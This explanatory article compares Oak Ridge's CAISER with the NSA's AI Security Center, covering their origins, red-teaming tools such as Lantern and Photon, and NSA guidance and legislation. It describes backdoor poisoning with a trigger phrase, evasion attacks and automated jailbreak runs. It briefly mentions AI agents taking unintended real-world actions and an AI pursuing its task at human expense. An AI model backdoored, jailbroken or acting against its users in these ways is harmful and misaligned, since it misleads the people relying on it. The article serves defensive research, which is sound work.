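# Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research and the NSA's AI Security Center compared

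## What are the two centers, and how did each begin?

The Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) and the NSA's AI Security Center are US government centers that work on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack, theft and damage. CAISER is a research center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, a civilian laboratory of the Department of Energy. The AI Security Center is a cybersecurity center inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and guards the government's most sensitive networks. The two centers were announced about a day apart in September 2023. Roughly, CAISER's scientists study how AI systems fail under attack and test them for federal agencies, while the NSA's staff promote secure use of AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and the companies that supply the military.

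The NSA launched its center as the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. It has been called the Super Intelligence Security Center since October 2026, following a White House order on vocabulary. It still protects the same technology.

### The parent institutions

Oak Ridge dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy owns the lab and funds it through its Office of Science, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it. The lab also works for other agencies. In its launch release for CAISER, it named the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the science arm of the Department of Homeland Security as partners, and it had already been handling health data for the Department of Veterans Affairs for years. Oak Ridge can show an agency that a system is breakable, but it has no authority to order anyone to fix it.

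The NSA is part of the Defense Department. Its two jobs are cybersecurity and signals intelligence, the collection of foreign communications and other electronic signals. In cybersecurity, it has a formal role with no equivalent at Oak Ridge. Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that the NSA is the designated federal manager for national security systems, the government information systems that hold classified material or serve military and intelligence work. The agency also has long-standing ties to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military.

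An agency that does both jobs may learn, by spying on foreign governments, what their hackers plan to do to American AI systems, and can then warn the people who run those systems. Gen. Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director in 2023, wanted the new center to be the agency's focal point for using foreign intelligence this way, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

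Oak Ridge's researchers, by contrast, work mostly from open science. Edmon Begoli, CAISER's founding director, spoke in April 2024 to the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum where journalists question officials on the record. When a reporter asked how much the center could see of other countries' AI, Begoli answered that the work did not depend on secret knowledge, because most of the relevant attacks appear in published papers. The hard part, he said, is keeping up with the attacks and checking which ones really work. CAISER does some of its own work in private, in the same guarded facility that holds the veterans' data. Begoli placed the lab between academia, government and companies.

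### What "AI security" means

The NSA, on its page for the renamed center, the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Its longer definition covers protecting training data, models, their abilities and their whole life cycle from digital attack, theft and damage. The agency treats this as an extension of ordinary secure software development. The extension is needed because an AI model gets its behavior from data as well as code, so an attacker can change what the model does without touching the code.

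Three basic attacks illustrate the three verbs.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data so that the finished model errs in a way the attacker chose. Begoli gave the reporters an example involving PDF files, which can carry malware. Suppose a company trains a detector on clean and infected PDFs, and an attacker inserts a particular phrase into the clean ones. The detector learns to associate that phrase with harmless documents, so when the attacker later sends an infected PDF containing the phrase, the detector lets the file through.

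The detector may still work perfectly well on everything else. Begoli complained that the usual tests measure whether a model recognizes what it should, but don't check whether someone has trained it to fail on cue. Poisoning also doesn't require control of much data. Begoli's colleague Amir Sadovnik pointed to research in which attackers bought expired websites that language models train on and filled them with their own text, using something like 0.1 or 0.01 percent of the training data. Developers often build a new model by refining an old one, so corruption planted early can survive six or seven rounds of refinement and end up in a later product.

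**Doing the wrong thing: the evasion attack.** Here the attacker leaves the training alone and alters the input. ORNL's launch release has a well-known example: a few small pieces of black tape on a stop sign can make it unrecognizable to a vehicle's autopilot. The lab was citing other people's studies there, but it has done similar work itself. In ORNL's *Turning AI into something we can trust* (2025), Begoli described how the center's researchers altered a photo of his face of the kind that automated passport gates use. To a person it still looked like Begoli, while the biometric system took it for somebody else. (Begoli had just passed through Heathrow without a human checking his passport, which is why the example came to mind. By his account the altering happened at the center, and he did not claim to have fooled the airport.)

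Such tricks work because a neural network learns its own features for telling things apart, rather than using ones a human designer might have picked, such as the distance between the eyes. Sadovnik said nobody knows exactly which features the network uses, so small changes that don't matter to a person can greatly affect its output.

A model retains traces of its training data. In **model inversion**, an attacker who has only the finished model can sometimes recover private training data from its responses or its internal numbers. A hospital that shares a model but keeps its patient files locked up may therefore still reveal some of those files.

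The three verbs match the attacks only loosely. A poisoned model, for example, has learned the wrong thing and will also do it. Model theft does not fit well under any of the verbs, and Nakasone listed it as a separate worry in 2023. Still, the grouping is close to the standard one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers data poisoning, evasion and privacy breaches, with abuse as a further category.

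The NSA's definition covers harm done to AI systems. CAISER's remit has been wider from the start and also includes some harm done by people using AI, such as deepfakes (synthetic video, audio or images that imitate real people).

### How CAISER began

Begoli traces Oak Ridge's center to a medical project. From about 2016 or 2017, Oak Ridge hosted a very large collection of veterans' genetic samples and health records for the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Begoli was a principal investigator on work that used it. His team was building machine learning models for problems such as suicide prevention and cancer when two awkward questions came up.

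One question was whether the team could safely share a model it had trained on veterans' records with another institution. Inversion meant that sharing might not be safe, and Begoli recalled that nobody could give a proper answer at the time, so the team did not share the models.

The other concerned models brought in from outside. Medical researchers commonly download a model that someone else has built, such as one that spots a certain condition well, and run it on their own patients' data. If that model helps decide which veterans should have surgery, it matters whether anyone tampered with its training, and Begoli's team couldn't establish that either. By his account, perhaps two or three people were thinking about such problems in 2017, and within two years the problems had become much more pressing.

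These doubts did not lead to a center until early 2023, when, according to Begoli, he and his colleagues started forming one. He pointed out that this was before President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave the Department of Energy work on testing AI systems, so the center was not a response to the order.

This account comes from one man, who gave it to reporters about six months after the launch. ORNL did not mention veterans in its own release. It presented CAISER as an expansion of an existing laboratory initiative on AI for science and national security, and Begoli spoke of "defining a new field of AI security research". The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns a personal motive and the other the center's place within the lab, but only the first explains why questions about data privacy and poisoned models came up so early at a lab better known for nuclear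 science and supercomputers.

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research probably launched on Wednesday, 27 September 2023. Ballard (2023) reported the news in the local technology press that day, in *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*, and the website of a Friends of ORNL group has the text of the release under the same date (FORNL, 2023). ORNL's own *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* gives only the month of the official launch, September 2023.

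### How the NSA's center began

The NSA's center came out of a staff review. In 2023 the agency and US Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations that Nakasone also led, each finished a study of how they would use AI. Matishak reported that one finding was a "clear need" to focus on AI security. According to the Associated Press, the NSA study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. So the NSA worried from the outset about foreign states stealing American models as well as tricking them, whereas Begoli traces Oak Ridge's center to concerns about patient privacy and untrustworthy downloads.

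Nakasone announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), a Defense Department news article, reported that it would consolidate the agency's existing AI security activities. Nakasone put it inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies and foreign partners to defend against hacking. He did not specify who would lead it or how big it might become, so it is hard to tell how much of the center was new capacity and how much was existing work under a new name.

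### Were the launches coordinated?

Two government centers for AI security appearing on consecutive days looks like a plan. No source shows that it was one.

The Oak Ridge release quotes officials from both of its named partners, the Air Force laboratory and Homeland Security, but does not mention the NSA. Nakasone listed "national labs" among the groups his center would work with, but the reports of his speech do not name Oak Ridge. In April 2024, during an hour of questions largely about national security, Begoli and Sadovnik did not bring up the NSA's center.

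This silence can't rule out contact between the two, since an intelligence agency might well prefer not to be mentioned in a laboratory's press release. But their separate histories make coincidence quite plausible. One center had been forming since early 2023, and the other followed an internal study. Both also appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release, when many institutions were deciding they needed to do something about AI.

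### The 2026 change of name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a fuller definition for Congress.

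For now, the new term, "superintelligence" (SI), means exactly what "AI" did. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order as defining SI by the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans. That includes a bank's fraud detector. This invites confusion because the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability, which the Super Intelligence Security Center does not specialize in.

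The NSA changed the name within weeks. On 1 October 2026, the website menu beside an NSA (2026) announcement on encryption still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The new name appeared later that month in an NSA (2026) release on preparing for AI-related incidents. The center's page seems to have been updated by find-and-replace. The agency now claims "decades-long SI expertise" there, and its definition of SI security repeats Nakasone's 2023 wording about learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing.

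The renaming is easily confused with a separate reorganization at the NSA. In September 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agency was replacing its directorates with five large units, one of them for AI. That unit is not the AI Security Center, but the reorganization may well affect the smaller center too, since Matishak's sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center.

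It is less clear whether CAISER has changed its name. The center used its original name on its main page, ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026, and ORNL was still using it elsewhere in August. Both dates fall before the order, so they don't show whether the name changed afterward, and no source shows a new name since. The Department of Energy, the parent department, has only partly adopted the new vocabulary. Giella found that it announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, while half of the 12 projects on the list kept "AI" in their names. A contractor also runs Oak Ridge, and it isn't obvious how far an order to federal agencies applies to the name of a contractor's research center.

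## What does Oak Ridge's center study, and for whom?

At the launch, ORNL promised federal agencies greater assurance that the AI tools they adopt can withstand attack. CAISER was to research AI vulnerabilities, develop ways to test AI tools for them, write strategic reports with industry and national security partners, and educate the public and policymakers. It would begin in four fields where the lab already had expertise: cybersecurity, biometrics, nuclear nonproliferation and geospatial intelligence, which uses satellite images and other location data to work out what is happening on the ground.

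Edmon Begoli directs the center, and Amir Sadovnik leads its research. Sadovnik is also one of its founders, according to his ORNL biography, *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*, and was an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee before joining the lab.

### The partners and the money

The center's two named partners at launch were the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) Science and Technology Directorate. Officials from both described their hopes in general terms. Col. Fred Garcia, who ran the Air Force directorate, expected the world to rush into using AI and wanted someone to study the weaknesses in the meantime. Dimitri Kusnezov, the DHS under secretary for science, wanted help understanding threats that were still some way off. His directorate also supports the department's purchasing, so it can use a lab that tests whether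 products break easily. Biometrics research seems a natural fit for a department that checks faces at the border, though neither official said so.

GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* names a third partner, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research.

Who funds the center is less clear. The launch release mentioned no budget or financial contribution from either partner. When the published work lists a funder, it is usually Oak Ridge itself, through Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the lab's internal research fund. Begoli said that the altered passport photo supported some of the lab's "security programs", which hints at outside sponsors, but he didn't name them.

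### Collect, reproduce, attack

Begoli and Sadovnik explained their method, which starts with reading papers, to the Defense Writers Group in April 2024. Begoli put the number of papers on attacking AI at 340,000 and said the center would probably need its own language model to keep up with them.

CAISER next reproduces the attacks, because a published attack may not work very well. Begoli said someone might get one running just well enough to finish a dissertation. CAISER then uses the working attacks in experiments on the models that agencies want to use. These experiments measure how a model performs when someone is trying to make it fail, rather than on the typical inputs used in a normal test.

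Begoli called this red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. He used the term mostly because agencies already knew it from cybersecurity, but he preferred "AI vulnerability research". Sadovnik thought red teaming of AI was still immature. Much of it consisted of hiring people to try to break a chatbot, and he wanted algorithms to search for weaknesses instead.

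The method depends on attacks carrying over from one model to another. Sadovnik argued that they do, because nearly all modern AI uses deep neural networks, whoever builds it. If he is right, the lab can learn something about foreign systems it will never get to inspect. He and Begoli said the lab had already demonstrated T-shirts with a logo that confuses face recognition, malware disguised so that an AI detector classifies it as ordinary software, and small patches that change what an image recognition system detects. Sadovnik said patches like these could cause a tank to be identified as a school bus.

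### The poisoned detector, step by step

In Begoli's example of the PDF malware detector, an attacker has planted a phrase in the clean training files. The detector therefore learns to count the phrase as evidence that a file is clean, just as it learns to count suspicious embedded scripts as evidence that a file is infected.

When an infected file contains the phrase, the infection counts as evidence that the file is malicious, and the phrase counts as evidence that it is safe. If the phrase carries more weight, the file gets through.

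An agency might test the detector on ten thousand ordinary infected PDFs before buying it. The detector could catch every one, since none of them contains the phrase. To find the back door, the tester has to try the phrase itself, which could be any string of English or computer code. Begoli said that detecting poison in a finished model is very difficult and takes a lot of computing.

He wanted to deal with the problem before training by certifying sources of data, much as inspectors certify food. But Sadovnik pointed out that malware keeps changing, so a detector trained only on old, trusted files soon falls behind. As compromises, he suggested that developers could screen out training examples that look odd or give less weight to data from doubtful sources. Some such methods existed in 2024, but he did not consider them mature.

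Begoli used the PDF detector as an illustration and did not claim to have built it. But he told ORNL that his team had carried out data poisoning at the lab and published a paper on poisoning language models so that they misclassified certain texts.

### The $20 deepfake

The center's best-known demonstration involved no attack on an AI system at all. A colleague, Sudarshan Srinivasan, took a YouTube video of Begoli giving a talk and blended it with his own face. The person in the result looked a bit like both men and spoke in Begoli's voice. Begoli told the reporters that it took 2.5 hours and cost $20. (He later told ORNL it took two hours.)

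He contrasted this with detection, which he suspected would take months and cost $100,000 for a fake of this quality. Good detectors look for signs such as blood flow under the skin. The $20 was a real expense but the $100,000 was a guess, so the faker's apparent 5,000-to-1 advantage is only a rough estimate. Both figures also reflect the technology of early 2024.

Sadovnik was more cautious about the harm. He asked how much worse machine-made propaganda is than propaganda written by a hundred hired people, and whether people would start believing false things or just stop believing anything. He said computer scientists weren't qualified to answer such questions and that the center needed social scientists. Begoli's remedy was mostly education, which he told ORNL was perhaps the most effective tool against deepfakes so far. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab's Pioneer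 Approach to AI* describes outreach to audiences from high school students to senior citizens.

### Existential risk

Begoli and Sadovnik also put existential risk, the possibility that AI could end humanity, within the center's scope, although the lab mostly talked about malware and face recognition. Begoli wanted to study it because people kept making the claim without anyone seriously checking it. He wanted to know whether it was hype and, if it was not, to "quantify the existential threat." He compared this to the Manhattan Project, when physicists had to work out whether a frightening theoretical possibility was real.

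He was exaggerating the neglect, since academic and nonprofit researchers had been working on the question for years. But he also argued that frightening stories help to sell AI and that companies concentrate on the problems that could hurt their profits. A government lab, with no product to protect, can study whether the technology might harm the country or humanity.

The danger Begoli imagined was a fairly simple system that is extremely good at the task it was built for and pursues it at human expense. It would not need to hate people to do this. If institutions had embedded such a system everywhere, they might not be able to remove it.

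Sadovnik had said at the start of the session that the center would not ignore existential risk, but "that's not our main focus", and that it was not part of the main threat from AI at the time. At a later summit for 40 researchers and guests, ORNL held technical talks in the morning and philosophical discussion in the afternoon about the nature of AI and how society might adjust to it. The research pillars that ORNL listed for the center in March 2026 do not include existential risk. They are security assessments of whole AI systems, large-scale testing, vulnerability research and AI for very small devices.

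### Lantern: one attack at a time

By 2026 ORNL was calling CAISER, its own center, "the nation's premier research center" for AI risks, but it cited no outside ranking. As evidence of the center's work, the lab named two tools, Lantern and Photon, which take opposite approaches.

Lantern is a workbench for crafting a single evasion attack by hand. Young, Brogan and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Lantern* (2025). Academic researchers usually run an attack on thousands of images and report the percentage that fool the model, but a real attacker may have only one photo and one system to beat, and will keep adjusting the attack until it works. The user uploads an image, chooses a model and an attack, marks the area that may be changed, and adjusts the settings. The tool then displays the original, the altered image and the difference between them. The attacks come from the Adversarial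 Robustness Toolbox, an existing open-source library with more than 30 evasion attacks.

Young and colleagues, who include Begoli and Sadovnik, work through two examples. In one, the user tries to make an image classifier mistake a minivan for a sports car by altering only the area around the bumper. They call the attack a success because the model classified the altered image as a minivan, but that would be a failure, since the picture showed a minivan. Presumably they meant "sports car".

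The other example targets a face recognition model called ArcFace. The main setting is epsilon, which limits how much the attack may change the image. When epsilon was above 0.1, the altered face was visibly noisy and would look suspicious. The researchers then tuned other settings, including how the software measures the size of a change. The L2 distance squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root, so one big change counts more than many small ones with the same total. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes. The researchers reported that tuning made the attack subtler and more effective.

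They give no success rates for either case, which fits their argument that bulk statistics miss the point. But that leaves no measurement of whether people make better attacks with Lantern than without it. They suggest connecting Lantern to other software that would supply more numbers.

### Photon: attacks in bulk

Photon automates the search that Sadovnik wanted in 2024. Jamison (2026) reported Photon's introduction on 25 March 2026 in *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale*.

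ORNL's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes how Photon starts with a catalog of attacks from the scientific literature and runs them against a target model. When an attack exposes a weakness, the software refines it while other runs keep looking for new weaknesses. The cycle ends when the target's performance stops getting worse. The search method comes from DeepHyper, an older Oak Ridge program that looks for the best settings for training a neural network. Photon uses the same method to look for the settings that make an attack most damaging.

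Many attack programs run at once on Frontier, the lab's supercomputer. They exchange results directly, without a central program assigning work, so an attack method that works for one program quickly spreads to the rest.

ORNL reports that Photon can run 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour. These are inputs designed to get a model to do things its developer has blocked. ORNL also reports keeping 1,920 graphics processors (GPUs) busy more than 95 percent of the time. That is about 5 percent of the 37,632 GPUs ORNL counts in Frontier. If the prompt rate and the 1,920 GPUs are from the same run, which ORNL does not specify, each GPU processes a prompt roughly every two minutes.

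The lab says human testers could need years to do the same, and the number of prompts supports that claim. At five minutes a prompt, one person would need 5,000 hours for 60,000 prompts, or about two and a half working years.

But none of these numbers measures whether the attacks work, since a computer can be 95 percent busy sending prompts that fail. ORNL has not published a success rate for Photon, named a model it has tested, or described a weakness it found.

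Some results may exist in restricted form. In its March 2026 report on projects paid for by the internal fund, ORNL (2026) lists "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale", by Begoli, Sadovnik, Photon engineer Jack Hutchins and two others. In place of a summary, the entry has a notice that the results are Controlled Unclassified Information, a label for material that is not secret but is restricted by the government. The entry doesn't mention Photon, though the team and title fit it closely. Withholding working attacks on widely used models would be sensible, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether Photon has found serious new flaws or mostly rediscovered old ones.

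### The cyber range, small devices and satellite images

CAISER tests AI-based cybersecurity defenses on the lab's cyber range, an isolated network that can imitate large organizations and the malware attacking them. The lab's more detailed publications in this area don't carry the center's name, although some of the same people worked on them. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), which Sadovnik co-authored, covers detecting and disarming polyglot files, which are each valid as two different file types and can slip malware past a scanner. Polyglots were also a topic at CAISER's summit.

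The Cyberwheel project has the clearest experimental design. ORNL describes it as a simulated network in which a defending program learns by trial and error, earning rewards for good moves. The defender learned to place decoys, fake servers that waste an intruder's time, in network layouts it hadn't been trained on. The researchers then moved it to a more realistic emulated network, where the attacking program targeted a decoy instead of the real server. Cyberwheel's running time grew only in proportion to the number of machines, while many other simulators struggled with more than 100. ORNL doesn't report how often the decoys worked.

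Sadovnik has co-written papers on autonomous cyber defense with the Cyberwheel researchers, and *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. The Cyberwheel simulator has also drawn interest at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where a team thanked two of the simulator's developers in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025).

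Cyberwheel and the lab's published work on TinyML, machine learning small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller, both use AI to protect networks rather than protecting AI itself. CAISER says it leads national research on TinyML models that stay reliable under attack, with uses including drones and long-lasting sensors. DRIFT, the project in ORNL's 2026 report, instead tested small models that watched network traffic for botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. Nearby computers trained the models, and a central server combined what they had learned without collecting the raw data. The combined models detected attacks, including ones they had not seen before, better than models trained at a single site, but the report gives no accuracy figures. None of CAISER's leaders is on the project's author list.

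An Oak Ridge study of satellite-style imagery is more directly about AI security. *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (2025), which has a co-author from a Knoxville high school, examined software that sharpens blurry images by filling in plausible detail. The researchers found that a maliciously trained sharpening model can produce pictures that look good but cause the next program to misidentify what is in them. An agency that downloaded such a model might therefore have no reason to suspect it. Once the model is in use, the attacker doesn't need the original blurry image or the correct labels. The abstract doesn't mention CAISER or give the size of the drop in accuracy.

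The center's stated interests in geospatial AI have also moved closer to combat. When a reporter asked about AI targeting in April 2024, Begoli answered that an energy lab doesn't deal with targeting and the battlefield. In 2026 the center's page listed "real-time battlefield assessments" among the uses of its geospatial AI. Such assessments are different from targeting, and ORNL's *AI for national security* describes lab technology that maps damage to buildings in Ukraine and Gaza. The center's page also describes CAISER's role in work on autonomous vehicles and nuclear nonproliferation but gives no findings for either.

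## What does the NSA's center do, and for whom?

The NSA's AI Security Center mainly gives advice, at least in public. Its job is to promote the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, so it serves many private companies as well as the officials who run classified or military networks. On its page for the center, the NSA describes the goal as defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, academia, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government.

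The agency has three tenets for this work: counter vulnerabilities in AI, build partnerships, and promote best practices. In its April 2024 press release for the center's first guidance, the NSA (2024) listed the partners as US industry, national labs, academia, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and select foreign partners. Only the third tenet produces much public evidence. The center publishes guidance, but if it quietly helped a contractor fix a weakness in a drone's vision system, neither side would have much reason to announce it.

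### Why it sits in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

The AI Security Center didn't have to build relationships with companies from scratch, because the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already works with the ones it needs to reach. The Collaboration Center runs partnerships with industry, provides cybersecurity services to defense contractors and works on standards and certifications. The NSA advertises its resources for contractors as free, and contractors that already use them have someone to ask about AI.

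According to MeriTalk, Nakasone wanted the NSA's foreign intelligence to inform best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for AI security. For example, if the NSA intercepted messages showing that foreign hackers planned to steal models through a certain kind of poorly protected login, publishing the messages would reveal that the agency was listening. But it could advise everyone to protect that kind of login without disclosing the evidence.

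This makes the center's advice hard for outsiders to evaluate. A sensible but generic recommendation might come from a valuable intercept or from an ordinary security textbook.

Nakasone also wanted the center to help companies understand threats to their intellectual property and to work with them to prevent theft. An AI developer's most valuable property is often its model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. A thief who copies them benefits from the developer's computing, data and research without paying for them.

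### April 2024: running AI that somebody else built

The center's first release was *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published on 15 April 2024, about half a year after the launch. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the civilian cyber defense agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), and the national cybersecurity centers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

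The NSA's guidance on deploying AI is for defense companies and national security system owners that run an outside developer's AI on their own machines or in a private cloud. It does not cover organizations that only use AI systems run by others, such as an office whose staff use a commercial chatbot.

Some of the recommendations are quite specific:

- Require the developer to supply a threat model, meaning an account of how somebody might attack the system.
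- Don't run a downloaded model on the organization's main network right away. Inspect it first in a separate, secure zone.
- Keep the weights in isolated storage, and require two people to be involved in any access to them, so that a single insider can't walk off with a copy.
- Have the model's interface return only the data that the task needs.

The last of these defends against model inversion. An image classifier could answer a query with just the word "cat", or it could add its exact confidence in a thousand possible labels. The longer answer gives an attacker far more information for reconstructing the training data. The agencies also suggest watching for rapid or repetitive inputs, since someone probing a model for weaknesses may have to query it many times.

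Most of the rest is ordinary computer security applied to AI: encryption, software updates, strong logins, backups and activity logs. These measures matter because a thief who can log in as an administrator doesn't need a clever attack on the model. But the guidance is thinner on attacks specific to AI. The agencies recommend inspecting downloaded models with AI-specific scanners for malicious code, "if and when available". Such a scanner would probably miss the back door in Begoli's poisoned PDF detector, which contains no malicious code. The agencies' main advice on poisoning is to examine the list of data sources when the developer provides one and to keep a catalog of trusted sources.

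The guidance also shows little sign of the NSA's secret knowledge. It names no hostile state and describes no actual attack on an AI system. One of its links goes to an explainer on types of cyberattack at Built In, a website about tech jobs. That knowledge may still have influenced which precautions were included, but readers can't check.

### May 2025: protecting the data

The second guidance, released on 22 May 2025, dealt with the data used to train and run AI systems. The NSA (2025) aimed it at system owners and administrators in the Defense Department, national security systems and the defense industrial base, including those who had not yet adopted AI. It had the same co-issuers as the first, except for Canada's center.

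The agencies covered three kinds of risk. The first is the data supply chain, where an organization uses data that others collected. The second is maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning. The third is data drift, which can happen without an attacker. As the world changes, incoming data gradually stops resembling the training data, and the model gets worse.

They recommended tracking where data comes from, using trusted computing infrastructure, and attaching digital signatures to approved versions of a dataset. A digital signature is a code computed from a file with a secret key. If anyone alters the file afterward, the signature no longer matches.

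Signatures would help against the expired-website trick that Sadovnik described. If somebody had signed the original pages, the attackers' replacement text would fail the check. But pages that were poisoned before anyone signed them would pass, so the agencies' advice on tracking the origin of data matters as well.

### October 2026: when AI agents misbehave in testing

On 20 October 2026 the center released guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation, jointly with other organizations. These included CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) center that evaluates AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI). The guidance is for people who defend networks in the AI and cybersecurity industries and those who protect national security systems and defense contractors. It is meant to help them prepare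 for, detect, respond to and recover from cases where an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user didn't intend.

The center's first two releases mainly concerned outsiders who attack AI systems, whereas this one concerns problems caused by the AI system itself.

### How much of the NSA's AI advice comes from the center?

The NSA's center has released at least three pieces of guidance in about three years. In July 2026, the agency's website listed three press releases tagged with the center's initials. Two were the guidance on deployment and data, and the other was about the agency's trip to RSA, a security industry conference. The third piece of guidance came out in October 2026. There may be others, since the tags may not be complete.

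In April 2024, the NSA said it planned guidance on data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing and red teaming, incident response, and recovery. The releases that clearly carry the center's name cover only data security and incidents, and the incident release was a joint effort with CAISI.

The NSA as a whole has published more than the center has. Its news listing includes guidelines on developing AI securely, which it issued with British and other partners in November 2023. That was after the center's launch, but the NSA counts the April 2024 guidance as the center's first. In December 2025, the NSA joined CISA, Australia's cybersecurity center and others in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places like factories and power plants. The announcement credits the NSA and does not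 mention the AI Security Center.

The same is true of the April 2026 announcement of *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, in which the NSA (2026) said it was joining Australia's center in releasing the document. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* covers another joint information sheet, on risks from the data, models, software, hardware and outside services used in an AI system. It is unclear whether the NSA's center contributed to that sheet.

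Some of the agency's AI publications fall outside AI security as the center uses the term. The NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) advises organizations on defending ordinary networks against hackers who use AI. The NSA reports that it checked the recommended defenses against attack plans written by AI and vulnerabilities found by AI, a more concrete claim of testing than any in the center's April 2024 guidance. In a June 2026 statement on the NSA's news page, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk.

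Staff from the center may well have worked on any of these documents. The NSA just hasn't credited them.

### What Congress put into law

An NSA director created the center, and a later director could have closed it. Congress has since given it a legal basis, though with fewer functions than some senators wanted.

In May 2024, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have required the center to run a research test-bed, a secure environment where company and university researchers could study AI security at a subsidized price. Researchers could have worked on companies' proprietary models there with the owners' consent. The NSA could have restricted their publications only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. The bill would also have required the center to coordinate with NIST's AI Safety Institute.

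That bill never became law, and AGORA's *Secure A.I. Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. A Senate intelligence bill from June 2024 included the same test-bed and link to NIST. It did not become law either, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024).

What did pass, in December 2024, was section 6504 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*. It has no test-bed and no mention of NIST. It gives the center two specific functions, which match the wording of the Warner and Tillis bill:

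- developing guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", which covers techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its secrecy, reliability or availability;
- promoting secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and the defense industrial base.

The director may add other functions. The law required the director to establish the center within 90 days, although the center had existed for over a year and had already published guidance. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024) described the provision as formalizing the center.

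In practice, the law makes the center harder to close. The director cannot close it until December 2027, three years after the law took effect. At least six months before closing it, the director must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining why and describing the center's effectiveness.

The law also requires the center to be inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which could complicate the NSA's reorganization. In *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, DiMolfetta (2026) expected the reorganization to begin in October 2026. The website menu beside that month's incident guidance still showed the AI Security Center in its old place.

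A year later, Congress gave the center another task, which addresses Nakasone's concern about intellectual property. Section 6601 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires guidance on defending AI technology against theft by hostile states. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) has the full wording. The NSA's director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI that a foreign state could exploit for theft or sabotage, and work out which parts of the supply chain or development process would most help a rival's AI program if the rival got access to them. Companies and research bodies can help voluntarily, and the NSA may provide computing resources.

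The section sets no deadline, and it lets the director publish the guidance at a classified level. None of the center's three public releases is a guide to preventing theft by foreign states. The guidance may be unfinished, or it may be finished but classified.

### What the Senate has proposed since

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would add to the center's duties. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent it to the full chamber in May 2026, but it is still a bill, so the center does not currently have any of the duties described below.

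Section 701 would have the center run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with AI developers that supply the military or the intelligence agencies. The center would write procedures for removing sensitive details from reports or lowering their classification so that companies could use them. Some company employees would hold security clearances. The companies could use the information only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity, and the program could not set standards for how they develop AI.

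The threats in question include foreign attempts to copy a model's abilities by extracting them through its outputs, as well as break-ins and sabotage. So the pilot would give companies some of the evidence that a public guide has to leave out. (The drafting could use some work. The bill limits participation to a "person" who is a United States citizen, which is a strange way to describe an AI company.)

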